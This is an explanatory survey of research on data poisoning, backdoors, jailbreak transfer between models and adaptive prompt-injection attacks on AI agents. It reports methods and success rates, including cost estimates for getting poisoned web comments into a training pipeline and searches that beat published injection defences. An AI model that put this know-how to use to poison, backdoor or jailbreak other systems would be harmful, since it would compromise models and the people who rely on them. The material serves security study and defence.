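| Target | 10% removed at random | Filtered again by a judge that knew the attack and target | Every answer paraphrased by another model |
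|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

Each figure comes from 50 questions, so differences of a few points mean little. The researchers say paraphrasing caused "marginal reductions", which understates its effect at least for Stalin, but three of the four preferences remained strong. In another test, they trained a classifier on real examples of the poison, which few defenders would have. It completely stopped the pro-Stalin attack on the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini and left the other attacks between 34% and 56%.

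In another version, mentions of Reagan acted as a trigger that made the model more favourable to Catholicism. This version survived both paraphrasing and the informed judge, and checks on the finished model were worse at detecting it than at detecting the plain version.

At least part of the preference for Catholicism travels through faint differences in meaning, which models from different families can all pick up. Feng and colleagues listed words that suggest Catholicism without naming it, such as "grace" and "reverence", and found that about one in every 200 rows of the published dataset contained one. A newer AI judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, rejected about half of the sampled rows that contained these words and 2% of those that didn't. When they regenerated the data with Gemini as the filter, students named Catholicism about half as often. Transfer through meaning also fits the results on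 jailbreaks, where readable attacks usually transferred better than gibberish.

Phantom Transfer still requires a lot from the attacker. The experiments cover only fine-tuning, and in most of them every example in the dataset was poisoned. An attacker might get a fully poisoned dataset into training by publishing one that looks useful and waiting for a developer to adopt it, but not by scattering text around the web.

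### Does the number of poisoned examples matter, or the share?

Studies seem to disagree on whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the training data. Souly and colleagues found that the number determines success and that adding clean data hardly dilutes the effect. Draganov and colleagues found that 2,000 poisoned examples mixed with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 mixed with 6,000, so doubling the number made no difference when the share stayed at 40%. Feng and colleagues found that adding clean answers weakened the attack.

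The stage of training can't explain the conflict, because Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning as in training from scratch. The trigger is a more likely explanation. Suppose that a share ε of the training data is poisoned, and that an input *x* is equally common in the clean and the poisoned part. If clean examples follow *x* with the output *y* with probability *p*₀, and poisoned ones with probability *p*₁, then the prediction that minimises the training loss is

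*p*(*y* | *x*) = (1 − ε) *p*₀(*y* | *x*) + ε *p*₁(*y* | *x*)

Ordinary requests appear in both the clean and poisoned parts, so the poison's influence on them therefore depends on its share. But if *x* contains a rare trigger, the clean part has no examples of it, and the best prediction is *p*₁, however small ε is. The model only has to see enough poisoned examples to learn *p*₁. Phantom Transfer's preferences come from ordinary requests, while the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted all had triggers.

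Real networks don't reach this ideal, and they generalise from one input to another, so the argument is only a plausible account. Diluting the triggered version of Phantom Transfer with clean data would test it, but Draganov and colleagues ran that version only with half the data poisoned. Hu and colleagues' results don't help either, because the dataset stayed the same size as the number of poisoned documents fell, so their share fell too.

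The number of examples can matter even without a trigger. In the experiments with number sequences, all the data came from the cat-loving teacher, so the share was always 100%. Training on 500,000 sequences instead of 10,000 still made the preference much stronger under most training settings, whereas repeating the same 10,000 up to 40 times was much less effective. Draganov and colleagues only compared datasets of 5,000 and 10,000 examples, which may be too narrow a range to show such an effect.

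Mathematical theory doesn't resolve the conflict yet. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, ask how much poison damages a model's general quality. They measure the damage Δ as the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, and in their training runs it roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ *C* ε^*a*

They prove that if the training loss changes smoothly with ε, the exponent *a* should normally be 2. A small share of poison moves the model's parameters by an amount proportional to ε. But a clean model is at a minimum of the loss, where the slope is nearly zero, so the damage grows only with the square of that movement. The exponents they measured weren't whole numbers, so something in real training must break the smoothness.

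Their candidate is rare but informative examples. A training process that limits the influence of extreme examples loses some of this information, while one that allows them more influence also gives poison more influence. In a simplified model where a number *q* describes how quickly extreme examples become rarer, the best compromise gives an exponent of *q*/(*q* + 2) if the number of dimensions stays in proportion to the amount of data, and 2 − 2/*q* if data is plentiful relative to the dimensions. With *q* = 3, these exponents are 0.6 and about 1.33, so cutting the poison to a tenth would reduce the damage about fourfold or about 21-fold, compared with a hundredfold in the smooth case.

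This theory is about the share of training data that is poisoned, but Halder and colleagues don't measure whether a backdoor works. Both patterns could hold at once, with a model's general quality depending on the share of poisoned documents and a backdoor's success depending on their number. That would favour the attacker, because as training sets grow, 250 documents would remain enough for a simple backdoor while the damage that might reveal them shrank towards zero.

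### Getting poison into the training set

All of these experiments start with the poison already in the data. Graf and colleagues studied whether an outsider could get it there by posting comments on other people's web pages. They took pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on, and replaced real comments in the stored copies with short questions and answers. They then ran the pages through the software that prepared the training data for Olmo 3, an open model:

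| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The planted comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes simple rules on length, repetition and so on | 28.8% |
| The page passes the test for English | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |

Multiplying the five shares gives about 0.13%. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the training set would therefore have to try about 192,000 pages (250 / 0.0013).

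Most of those attempts would be on pages without comments, though, which an attacker can skip. On pages that have comments, about 4% of planted comments get through, so the attacker would need to post only about 6,300. Software can post that many, and about 23% of the pages where Graf and colleagues found comment systems seemed to accept comments without an account. At that 4% rate, the 500,000 documents behind Hu and colleagues' 92.7% would take more than 12 million comments.

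Even 6,300 posted comments are probably too few for the gibberish backdoor. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, while Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If the amount of poisoned text matters more than the number of documents, the attacker would need about 8,400 comments in the training set, and would have to post more than 200,000 to get them there. Neither study tested which matters more.

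Modern data preparation also tends to remove gibberish. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. When Graf and colleagues did this, only 1.2% of the gibberish poisons survived, along with 6.7% of the triggers in a set of jailbreak poisons. Claims that one company is better than another survived 65.3% of the time. The backdoor that takes the least effort to plant is therefore among the easiest to remove by accident, while most fluent false claims remain in the training data. The declarations that Hu and colleagues wrote are fluent too, but they also need their trigger to survive, and a file path might be more likely to survive than a string of punctuation marks.

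Graf and colleagues didn't post anything on live websites, where spam filters and moderators would remove some comments. Developers of commercial models may also filter their data differently. But an attacker doesn't seem to lose much by being unable to test comments on the target's own filters. Some developers publish their filters, so an attacker can practise on those. And when Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 repeatedly revise comments based on the filters' results, the share that passed didn't rise significantly.

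Advertisements were not a practical way to get poisoned text into training data. The researchers found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in the archived pages, because advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's scripts. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a browser, most advertisements appeared in separate frames that the page's own text doesn't include. Earlier researchers found more direct routes, such as buying expired web addresses that public datasets still pointed to, or editing Wikipedia.

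### The disadvantage of moving first

Souly and colleagues defend publishing their work by arguing that the attacker has to choose the poison first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the trained model. The defender can also use methods that didn't exist when the attacker wrote the poison.

Phantom Transfer already faces this problem. Draganov and colleagues released it in February 2026, and by September Jürß and Liò could often identify the bias in such a dataset (*Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, 2026). They averaged the representations of all its answers, subtracted the average for clean answers to the same requests, and listed the 20 topics from a large vocabulary that were closest to the result. When they had a clean version of the model that wrote the data, the list contained a term related to the true bias 97% of the time, and one related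 to a different tested bias 7% of the time. Without the clean version, the figures were 57% and 11%. The method doesn't reveal which examples to remove, but a suspicious developer could discard the whole dataset. They tried it only on fully poisoned datasets.

The longest record of this disadvantage comes from people who poison images to protect themselves. Fawkes, a tool released in 2020, subtly alters a person's photographs so that a face-recognition system trained on them fails to recognise that person in new ones. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways around it. A company can use the public tool to make its own altered photographs and train its system to cope with them, or it can keep a person's altered photographs until a better face-recognition model is available. The person can't improve the protection on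 copies the company has already downloaded.

Researchers have also found ways to counter tools made for artists. Glaze (2023) alters pictures to stop image generators from learning an artist's style. Nightshade, from the same research group, is designed to corrupt what a generator learns about a subject, such as dogs, and its makers reported that fewer than 100 altered images could do this. Hönig, Rando and colleagues showed in 2024 that simple steps, such as adding noise to a picture and then upscaling it, removed much of Glaze's protection. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained on examples to detect and remove Nightshade's changes. The network also worked on changes made by other tools.

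Those tools were public, so their opponents could produce as many examples as they liked. A criminal wouldn't publish a poisoning tool, and developers may not look for a poison they have never heard of. If they find it only after training, they may have to retrain the model. In Hu and colleagues' attack, the poison fixes the trigger and the address of the script, but the attacker can still rewrite the script at any time until someone discovers the address and blocks it.

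## What do separately trained models share, and when is it not enough?

Models trained separately on similar data learn much of the same information and many of the same weaknesses, so an attack made on one can work on another. But each model encodes what it learns in its own internal coordinates, so attacks that depend on those coordinates usually fail on every model except close relatives of the one they were made on.

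Researchers have explained why attacks transfer between models by pointing to fragile patterns in the training data, aligned gradients, similar representations and similar safety training. These explanations overlap, and several may apply to the same attack.

### Fragile patterns in the data

Suppose photographs of cats tend to contain a faint texture that photographs of dogs lack and that people don't notice. A classifier trained for accuracy will learn to use the texture because it helps predict the label. An attacker who adds the texture to a photograph of a dog may then get the label "cat". The texture is a property of the photographs, so a second classifier trained on similar ones will probably learn it too, and the same altered image will fool both.

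Researchers call such a pattern a non-robust feature. It predicts the label on ordinary images, but a tiny change to the image can reverse the pattern. Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that different models tend to learn similar non-robust features, as Ball, Hasrati and colleagues recount in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025).

People may be sensitive to some of these patterns too. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) cites evidence that images made to fool neural networks also fool people who see them only briefly. This suggests that the images exploit more than accidents of one network's training.

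### How much agreement is enough?

An attack can transfer between two models that agree only roughly. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), Goodfellow gives a simple example with two logistic regressions, classifiers that multiply each pixel by a weight and add up the results. They learned to tell handwritten 3s from 7s using different sets of examples. Their weights came out similar, so similar changes to an image would fool both.

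A made-up example shows how much partial agreement between models helps an attacker. Suppose the target model weights each of its 1,000 inputs by +0.01 or −0.01, and its label depends on whether the weighted total is above zero. The attacker can change each input by at most ε.

An attacker who knows the target's weights raises every input with a positive weight and lowers every input with a negative weight. Each change adds 0.01ε to the total, so together they add 10ε.

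An open-loop attacker has to use a surrogate's weights instead. Suppose the signs of those weights match the target's for 60% of the inputs. Then 600 of the changes push the target's total up by 6ε, and the other 400 push it down by 4ε. The total rises by 2ε, a fifth of what the attacker could have achieved with full access. For *n* weights of size *w*, if a share *p* of the signs match, the formula is

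effect on the target = (2*p* − 1) *n w* ε

A fifth of the full-access attacker's effect is often enough. If the total starts at −0.1, the attacker with full access needs an ε just above 0.01 to cross the boundary, and the open-loop attacker needs one just above 0.05. If the inputs are pixel values between 0 and 1, both are within the limit of 16/255 (about 0.063) that most of the recent image attacks use. Random noise of the same size would typically move the total by only about 0.3ε, and in the wrong direction half the time.

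Using more surrogates helps in this example. Suppose the attacker has five, each matching 60% of the target's signs, with independent mistakes. If the attacker uses the majority sign for each input, about 68% of the signs will match, and the effect on the target rises from 2ε to almost 3.7ε. Real surrogates make overlapping mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

Although neural networks aren't linear, a small enough change to the input has a nearly linear effect on the output, which the gradient describes. A change along the surrogate's gradient therefore has only a fraction of the effect on the target that an equally long change along the target's own gradient would have. That fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. In the example, the cosine is 0.2 and the angle is about 78 degrees, so an attack can transfer even between models whose gradients are almost perpendicular.

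Work from the 2010s supports this. Ball and colleagues report that in 2017 Tramèr and colleagues identified conditions on the data under which attacks transfer between linear and quadratic models. In 2019, Demontis and colleagues argued that transfer also depends on how complex the models are and how similar their gradients are. A more complex surrogate can presumably fit more quirks of its own training data, which adds parts to its gradient that the target's gradient lacks.

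The same reasoning may explain why targeted attacks transferred so badly between early image classifiers. When a classifier has a thousand labels, an untargeted attack that pushes an image away from its true label will probably leave some other label on top, and any wrong label counts as success. A targeted attack has to raise one chosen label above the other 999, and the changes that don't work as intended on the target model may also raise several of those others.

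### Similar representations

Aligned gradients describe the effect of small changes to an input, but a jailbreak can be a whole page of text. For language models, researchers have instead studied how models represent inputs. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the "Platonic representation hypothesis", which says that models trained on different data, for different purposes and even on different kinds of input are converging on the same statistical picture of the world.

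Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested whether such convergence predicts which jailbreaks transfer. They compared models using a measure from Huh and colleagues:

1. They ran 10,000 harmless prompts through each model and recorded the vector for each prompt's last token, about 80% of the way through the model's layers.
2. For each prompt, they listed the 100 other prompts whose vectors were closest to it.
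3. They divided the number of neighbour pairs that appeared in both models' lists by the number that appeared in at least one.

If two models share *s* of each prompt's 100 neighbours on average, their similarity is *s*/(200 − *s*). Sharing half of the neighbours gives 0.33. Two random lists would share about one neighbour, giving about 0.005. All the prompts are harmless, so a high similarity can't simply reflect two models refusing the same requests.

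The jailbreak test covered 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. Angell and colleagues applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 inputs. They sampled ten answers to each input from every model, and a judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how helpful and harmful it was. A jailbreak's strength on the surrogate was its average score over the ten answers. A jailbreak counted as successful on the target if at least one of the ten answers scored 0.5 or higher.

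They then tested how well a jailbreak's strength on one model (the surrogate) predicted its success on another (the target). They calculated the probability that a randomly chosen jailbreak that worked on the target had been stronger on the surrogate than a randomly chosen one that failed. Random guessing would give 0.5. The predictions were never poor for very similar models. They were also good for some dissimilar pairs, so models can share weaknesses that the similarity measure misses.

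The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which Angell and colleagues take as a sign that it strengthens with scale. But only six of the 20 models are that large, and three of those are 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama. The six form only 15 pairs, some of them between closely related models. The researchers also chose the 80% depth because it predicted transfer best, which probably makes the relationship look a little stronger than it is. And the statistic measures only whether the attacker can tell which jailbreaks are most likely to transfer, so it could be high even for a target that resisted 99% of them.

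### Making a surrogate more like its target

Correlation can't show that similarity causes transfer, so Angell and colleagues tried to make a surrogate model more similar to its target. They trained the surrogate, which came from a different model family, to imitate the target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They also included 5,120 of the surrogate's own refusals of harmful requests so that it wouldn't lose its safety training.

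The experiment covered three pairs of models. When Qwen-2.5 14B learned from Gemma-2 27B, their similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours in every 100 to about 59. Similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the surrogate worked better on the target after this training, both in the fixed set of jailbreaks and among new GCG suffixes optimised on the retrained surrogate.

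The experiment supports the idea that similar representations help attacks transfer, but the result has another possible explanation. Training on thousands of refusals may have made the surrogates harder to jailbreak. Only stronger jailbreaks would then have worked on them, and those would transfer better even without more similar representations, as with the injections that worked on the most resistant agents. A surrogate trained on the same refusals but on answers from an unrelated model would help separate the two effects. Transfer also didn't rise in step with similarity, which jumped early in training and then levelled off.

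Like the attack that trained a local "mirror" model, this isn't fully open-loop, because the attacker needs tens of thousands of answers from the target. An attacker could avoid querying it if someone else had already trained an open model on the target's answers, as Vicuna's developers did with ChatGPT's.

*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, the 2026 version of the study by Angell and colleagues, adds that jailbreaks in which the model plays a persona transfer far more often than ones written in a cipher. It suggests that natural language draws on representations that models share, whereas ciphers exploit quirks of individual models. But the smallest models probably can't read most ciphers, so a cipher that works on a capable surrogate would fail on them whatever their representations. This simpler explanation may account for part of the difference.

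### Similar safety training

Developers also train nearly all chatbots to follow instructions and to refuse roughly the same kinds of harmful requests. An attack that weakens refusal in one chatbot could weaken it in others.

Ball and colleagues looked for signs of this inside four small and medium-sized open models, using a "refusal direction" that Arditi and colleagues described in 2024. To find it, researchers average a model's vectors for harmful prompts and subtract the average for harmless ones:

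*v* = (average vector for harmful prompts) − (average vector for harmless prompts)

Adding *v* to the model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model refuse fewer harmful ones. If *a* is the vector for a harmful request and *a*ₛ the vector for the same request with a suffix, the suffix's push away from refusal is

push = *a* · *v* − *a*ₛ · *v*

Ball and colleagues used GCG to make 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, or 10,000 per model, and then tried them on the other requests. Suffixes that pushed the model further away from the refusal direction worked on more requests. Requests that were less aligned with that direction to begin with were easier to jailbreak. Shifts in other directions had a smaller effect, which varied by model. Similarity in meaning between two requests explained less than 5% of the variation in success. Some suffixes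 failed on the request they were made for but worked on others.

This suggests that a successful suffix acts on the decision to refuse more than on the subject of the request. Most of these results are about transfer between requests on a single model, so they are only indirect evidence about transfer between models. Suffixes might also transfer between models because developers use similar examples to train their models to refuse, usually harmful requests in plain language. Text that makes a request look unlike those examples could then make several models less likely to refuse, even though each has its own refusal direction.

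Angell and colleagues argue that jailbreaks exploit a deeper flaw in how models represent text, not merely safety training's failure to cover unusual inputs. The two explanations may be compatible. If two models represent requests similarly and go through similar safety training, their boundaries between harmful and harmless requests will probably be similar. But safety training must also matter in its own right, since Meade and colleagues' suffixes transferred less often to models with preference training.

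Models that start from the same weights have even more in common. *One Leak Away* (2025) describes an attacker who knows which open model a company fine-tuned but can't see the fine-tuned version. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict from the open model's activations whether a jailbreak would transfer, using several fine-tuned versions for training. For versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat, the classifiers were right about 75% of the time or more on a version not used in training, provided they used activations from about the fifteenth layer onwards. The attacker can then optimise prompts so that the classifiers predict they will transfer, before sending anything to the target.

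### Same outputs, different coordinates

Two models can give identical answers to every input and still not share every vulnerability. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, prove this with a simple model. A network turns an input *x* into a vector φ(*x*) of *H* numbers, and a list of weights *w* turns that vector into an output:

*f*(*x*) = *w* · φ(*x*)

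They build a second network by applying an invertible matrix *Q*, such as a rotation, to the coordinates, and adjusting the weights to compensate. Its vector is *Q*⁻¹φ(*x*) and its weights are *Q*ᵀ*w*. The two adjustments cancel, so the output is the same for every input:

(*Q*ᵀ*w*) · (*Q*⁻¹φ(*x*)) = *w* · φ(*x*)

An attack on the input therefore transfers perfectly. Whatever an altered image does to the first network, it does to the second.

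Now suppose the attacker can reach inside the network and add a vector δ to the representation. On the first network, this changes the output by *w* · δ. On the second, the same δ changes it by *w* · (*Q*δ). For a δ of limited length, the best choice against the first network points in the same direction as *w*. The share of its effect that carries over to the second is

*R* = *w* · (*Qw*) / ‖*w*‖² = cos θ

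where θ is the angle between *w* and *Qw*. If *Q* is a random rotation, the direction of *Qw* is random too, and in a space with many dimensions a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to *w*. The average of *R* is zero, because the attack is as likely to backfire as to work. Its average size, ignoring the sign, is about √(2/(π*H*)). Llama 3 8B has vectors of 4,096 numbers, and at that size the transferred effect is about 1.2% of the original.

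That average shrinks only with the square root of *H*. What shrinks exponentially is the chance of a large effect:

Pr(|*R*| ≥ *t*) ≤ 2 exp(−(*H* − 1)*t*²/2)

In the earlier example, the open-loop attacker kept a fifth of the full effect. With 4,096 dimensions and a random rotation, the chance of keeping that much is less than one in 10³⁵. The earlier attacker kept more because it changed the inputs, which represent the same things in both models. Input 17 might be the same pixel for both, so their weights on it can agree. But nothing in training makes the seventeenth number of one model's internal vector correspond to the seventeenth number of another's.

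### Testing the theory on real models

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation, so they looked for the same pattern in trained ones. They trained ten image classifiers with the same design and data but different random starting points. Attacks that altered the images worked nearly as well on other classifiers as on the ones they were made for, but attacks that altered a layer's activations mostly failed on other classifiers. Attacks on the earliest layer they tested sometimes carried over, perhaps because the networks' representations hadn't diverged much by that point. Using more surrogates didn't help.

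For language models, Gupta and colleagues used soft prompts, which are sequences of vectors that an attacker optimises and inserts directly in front of the text, without having to find words that produce them. Nobody can do this to a commercial chatbot through its ordinary interface, but it is a good test of the theory. They optimised soft prompts of 80 vectors on each of eight models and tried them on other models whose vectors had the same length. The prompts jailbroke the model they were optimised on, with results that varied a good deal from run to run, but hardly ever worked on another.

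Soft prompts did transfer between versions of a single model. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on three different datasets and saved copies during training. Many soft prompts made on one copy worked just as well on the others. They also compared the vectors that pairs of models produced for the same text. The average cosine similarity between the Llama copies was above 0.9, so their vectors pointed in nearly the same direction. Between independently developed models, it was below 0.05.

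This is compatible with Angell and colleagues' finding that independently developed models can be quite similar, because the two studies measure similarity differently. Angell and colleagues compared lists of neighbours. Rotating all of a model's vectors leaves those lists unchanged but completely changes the model's cosine similarity to other models. Gupta and colleagues also used CKA, a measure that ignores rotation, and some independently developed models scored as high as 0.99 on it. Such models can arrange the same ideas in nearly the same pattern and still use different coordinates.

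An attack made of raw vectors needs the two models' coordinates to match, but an attack made of ordinary text needs only the pattern to match, because each model translates the text into its own coordinates. JailBound's last step, which turns optimised vectors back into words, may be useful for this reason. The same distinction may apply to poisoned data. In subliminal learning, number sequences passed on a preference reliably only between models built on the same base, while Phantom Transfer's readable answers worked across model families.

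### Images that fail to jailbreak

A puzzle about image jailbreaks led Gupta and colleagues to their theory. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) attacked and tested more than 40 open multimodal models. For each attack, they optimised one image to make a model more likely to give harmful answers to a wide range of requests. The image always worked on the model they attacked, usually after fewer than 500 optimisation steps, but almost never worked on any other model.

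Attacks failed to transfer between two models even when both had the same vision encoder or language model. An image crafted against eight models at once jailbroke all eight but none outside the group. The eight models seem to have shared almost nothing that averaging across them could strengthen.

Schaeffer and colleagues then tested transfer to models that had started from identical weights, including the layer connecting the encoder to the language model, and differed only in having some extra training data. A judge scored how harmful and useful the answers were. The score rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the attacked model. Further training also reduced transfer. An image made on a model after one pass through its training data scored only about 40% on the same model after three passes, while images that hadn't been optimised scored about 30%.

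An attacker with many near-copies of the target could do better. Images optimised on eight close relatives worked almost as well on most of the targets as images optimised on the targets themselves. The exception was a model whose connecting layer was trained in a separate stage before the language model was trained, and no image transferred to it.

Gupta and colleagues' explanation also centres on the connecting layer. Each developer trains this layer from scratch, so it sends images to different places in the language model's vector space. They found no pair of multimodal models with similar image vectors just after this layer. Attacks did transfer when they skipped the layer and optimised the vectors that enter the language model. Text jailbreaks, which never pass through the layer, transferred between the same kinds of multimodal model at rates from 0% to 100%, and transferred best when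 the two models shared a language model.

Gupta and colleagues therefore treat an image as an attack on the representation rather than the input. The analogy is useful, but their own proof shows that it can't be the whole explanation. Pixels are an input that every model receives in the same form. If two models responded identically to all images, an image that jailbroke one would jailbreak the other, even if their connecting layers differed. So the models must respond differently to these particular images, and the reason still needs explaining.

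### A partial success on small models

Better-designed images can jailbreak other models, at least small ones. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes UltraBreak, which needs only one surrogate, the open model Qwen2-VL-7B. It changes earlier methods in two main ways. First, it randomly rotates, resizes and moves the image during optimisation and penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, so that fragile pixel patterns don't survive. Second, it rewards any answer close in meaning to the harmful one, instead of requiring an exact sequence of words.

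They tried one image per set-up on many harmful requests. The open models faced requests from AdvBench, and the commercial models faced a smaller mix:

| Target model | Harmful answers without an attack | With UltraBreak |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.0% | 35.8% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 2.1% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 26.0% | 38.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28.0% | 42.0% |
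| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5 | 24.0% | 26.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.0% | 20.0% |

The attack essentially failed on the two most capable models. Their rates are all multiples of 2%, which suggests a test of about 50 requests, so the gain on GPT-5 may be a single extra answer. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the attack made harmful answers less common, perhaps because the image or the accompanying wording made the request look more suspicious. The high rates without an attack suggest that many of the requests were fairly mild. Cui and colleagues had left out the most harmful ones when they tested the smaller commercial models.

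The image was responsible for the attack's success on the three open models in the table. The attack also includes a text instruction for how the model should begin its answer, but that text alone succeeded on at most about 10% of requests to any of the three. On another open model, LLaVA-v1.6, the text alone succeeded 91% of the time, and adding the image barely changed the result.

Cui and colleagues attribute UltraBreak's failure on frontier models to the models' size. In smaller tests, the attack transferred better from a surrogate with 7 billion parameters than from one with 2 billion, and it worked less well on larger targets. An attacker with a much larger surrogate might therefore do better. But frontier models probably also have better safety training than small open ones, and this experiment can't separate the effect of size from the effect of safety training.

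### Why altered images still change descriptions

Altered images can make closed models describe the wrong scene, and the best attacks succeed roughly 60% to 80% of the time. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, the revised version of the study by Gupta and colleagues, is hard to reconcile with this result. It argues that attacks don't transfer because changes to an image become perpendicular vectors in different models. But the models in the description tests also have their own connecting layers, and the attacks still succeed.

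The likely reason is that the two kinds of attack have different goals. An attacker who wants a picture of a dog described as a street market can imitate a real photograph of a street market. Every encoder has learned to represent such photographs, and every connecting layer has learned to translate those representations into a form its language model can use. If the target's encoder represents the altered image much as it would a real street market, the rest of the system will process it as usual and describe a street market. The models' different coordinates don't matter here, just as they didn't for text.

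No ordinary photograph means "comply with every harmful request", so an attacker who wants an image to have that effect must search for vectors that happen to disrupt the surrogate's safety training. These vectors may be unlike any that real photographs produce, and developers don't train their models to treat them in any particular way. Two connecting layers could therefore handle all ordinary pictures alike and still map these vectors to unrelated outputs.

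Some of the evidence fits this account. Gupta and colleagues found that multimodal models with the same underlying language model represent ordinary images very similarly by their final layer, even though the vectors differ just after the connecting layer. UltraBreak's random rotations and smoothing produced images with patterns that resemble letters, and Cui and colleagues suggest these patterns transfer because many models learn to read text in images. Without the rotations and smoothing, success on Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 35.8% to 2.3%, although the image still worked well on the surrogate. But no single experiment here compares the two goals on the same models with the same limits on the image, so the explanation is still a hypothesis.

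If it is right, an attacker should do better with an image whose meaning is plain. An older method, FigStep, writes part of a harmful request in the picture and asks the model to complete it. It needs no surrogate or gradients, but it needs a new picture for each request. In Cui and colleagues' tests on five open models, FigStep averaged 66.5%, compared with 40.6% for the same requests without an attack and 71.1% for UltraBreak.

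## How much stronger is an attacker who gets feedback?

Feedback can turn an attack that almost never works into one that usually does, especially when the defence has learned to recognise known attacks. But in published comparisons, the attackers who get feedback often have other advantages, such as newer wording, more attempts or knowledge of the defence. An open-loop attacker can have those as well, so the published gaps in success rate tend to overstate how much feedback alone helps.

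### Twelve defences that had looked strong

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues got past most of 12 defences more than 90% of the time, although the original tests of most of these defences had found success rates near zero. Each of their attacks runs in a loop in which the attacker writes candidate texts, tries them on the defended system, scores the results and uses the best texts to write the next batch. In the search version, one language model writes the candidates after reading earlier attempts and the target's replies, and another scores each attempt from 1 to 10. Without graded scores, the attacker would learn only whether an attempt had worked, so all failures would look alike and the search would be close to random guessing.

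The researchers ran this search on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, with up to 800 queries per scenario. They compared it with a single fixed template that comes with AgentDojo:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
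| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching only change the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text the agent should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. They failed worst on MetaSecAlign 70B, a model trained to resist injections. The fixed attack succeeded 1% of the time against Spotlighting and 4% against Prompt Sandwiching, while the search succeeded 99% of the time against both. But the fixed attack succeeded only 5% of the time on that model even with no added defence, so the two defences contributed little to the low rates.

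The zero success rates on GPT-5 Mini are even less informative. The fixed template never worked on that model, with or without a defence, perhaps because OpenAI had trained it to resist well-known attacks of this kind. A newly written attack might have done better, even without feedback.

One test separates the effect of feedback from the effect of knowing the defence. The defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent makes the same tool calls in both runs, planted text probably caused them. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search got past MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how it worked, and 95% when the attacker had read about its design. Reading about a published defence doesn't require feedback, so an open-loop attacker can do it too.

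### Revising an attack or merely repeating it

Adaptive attackers usually get many attempts, while a fixed attack gets one. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) describes a test of seven web agents on 1,024 tasks. The attacker started with an existing injection and could revise it until it worked, for up to 64 attempts. The original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, and the adaptive attacks succeeded on 31% to 95%.

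Repetition alone could produce part of this gap. If an attempt succeeds with average probability *p*, then 64 independent repeats succeed on at most

1 − (1 − *p*)⁶⁴

of the tasks, and on fewer if some tasks are harder than others. Applying this formula to four of the agents gives:

| Target | Original injection | Most that 64 repeats could achieve | Up to 64 adaptive attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
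| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 32% | 78.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 30.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 85% | 92.9% |

On GPT-5.5 and Haiku 4.5, the attacker must have gained something from changing the text. On Sonnet 5, repetition could explain the whole increase, but it probably doesn't, because an injection that fails once on a task will often fail again. A better control would be 64 different texts, all written in advance. Without that control, we can't tell how much of the gain came from reading the agent's responses and how much from trying new wording.

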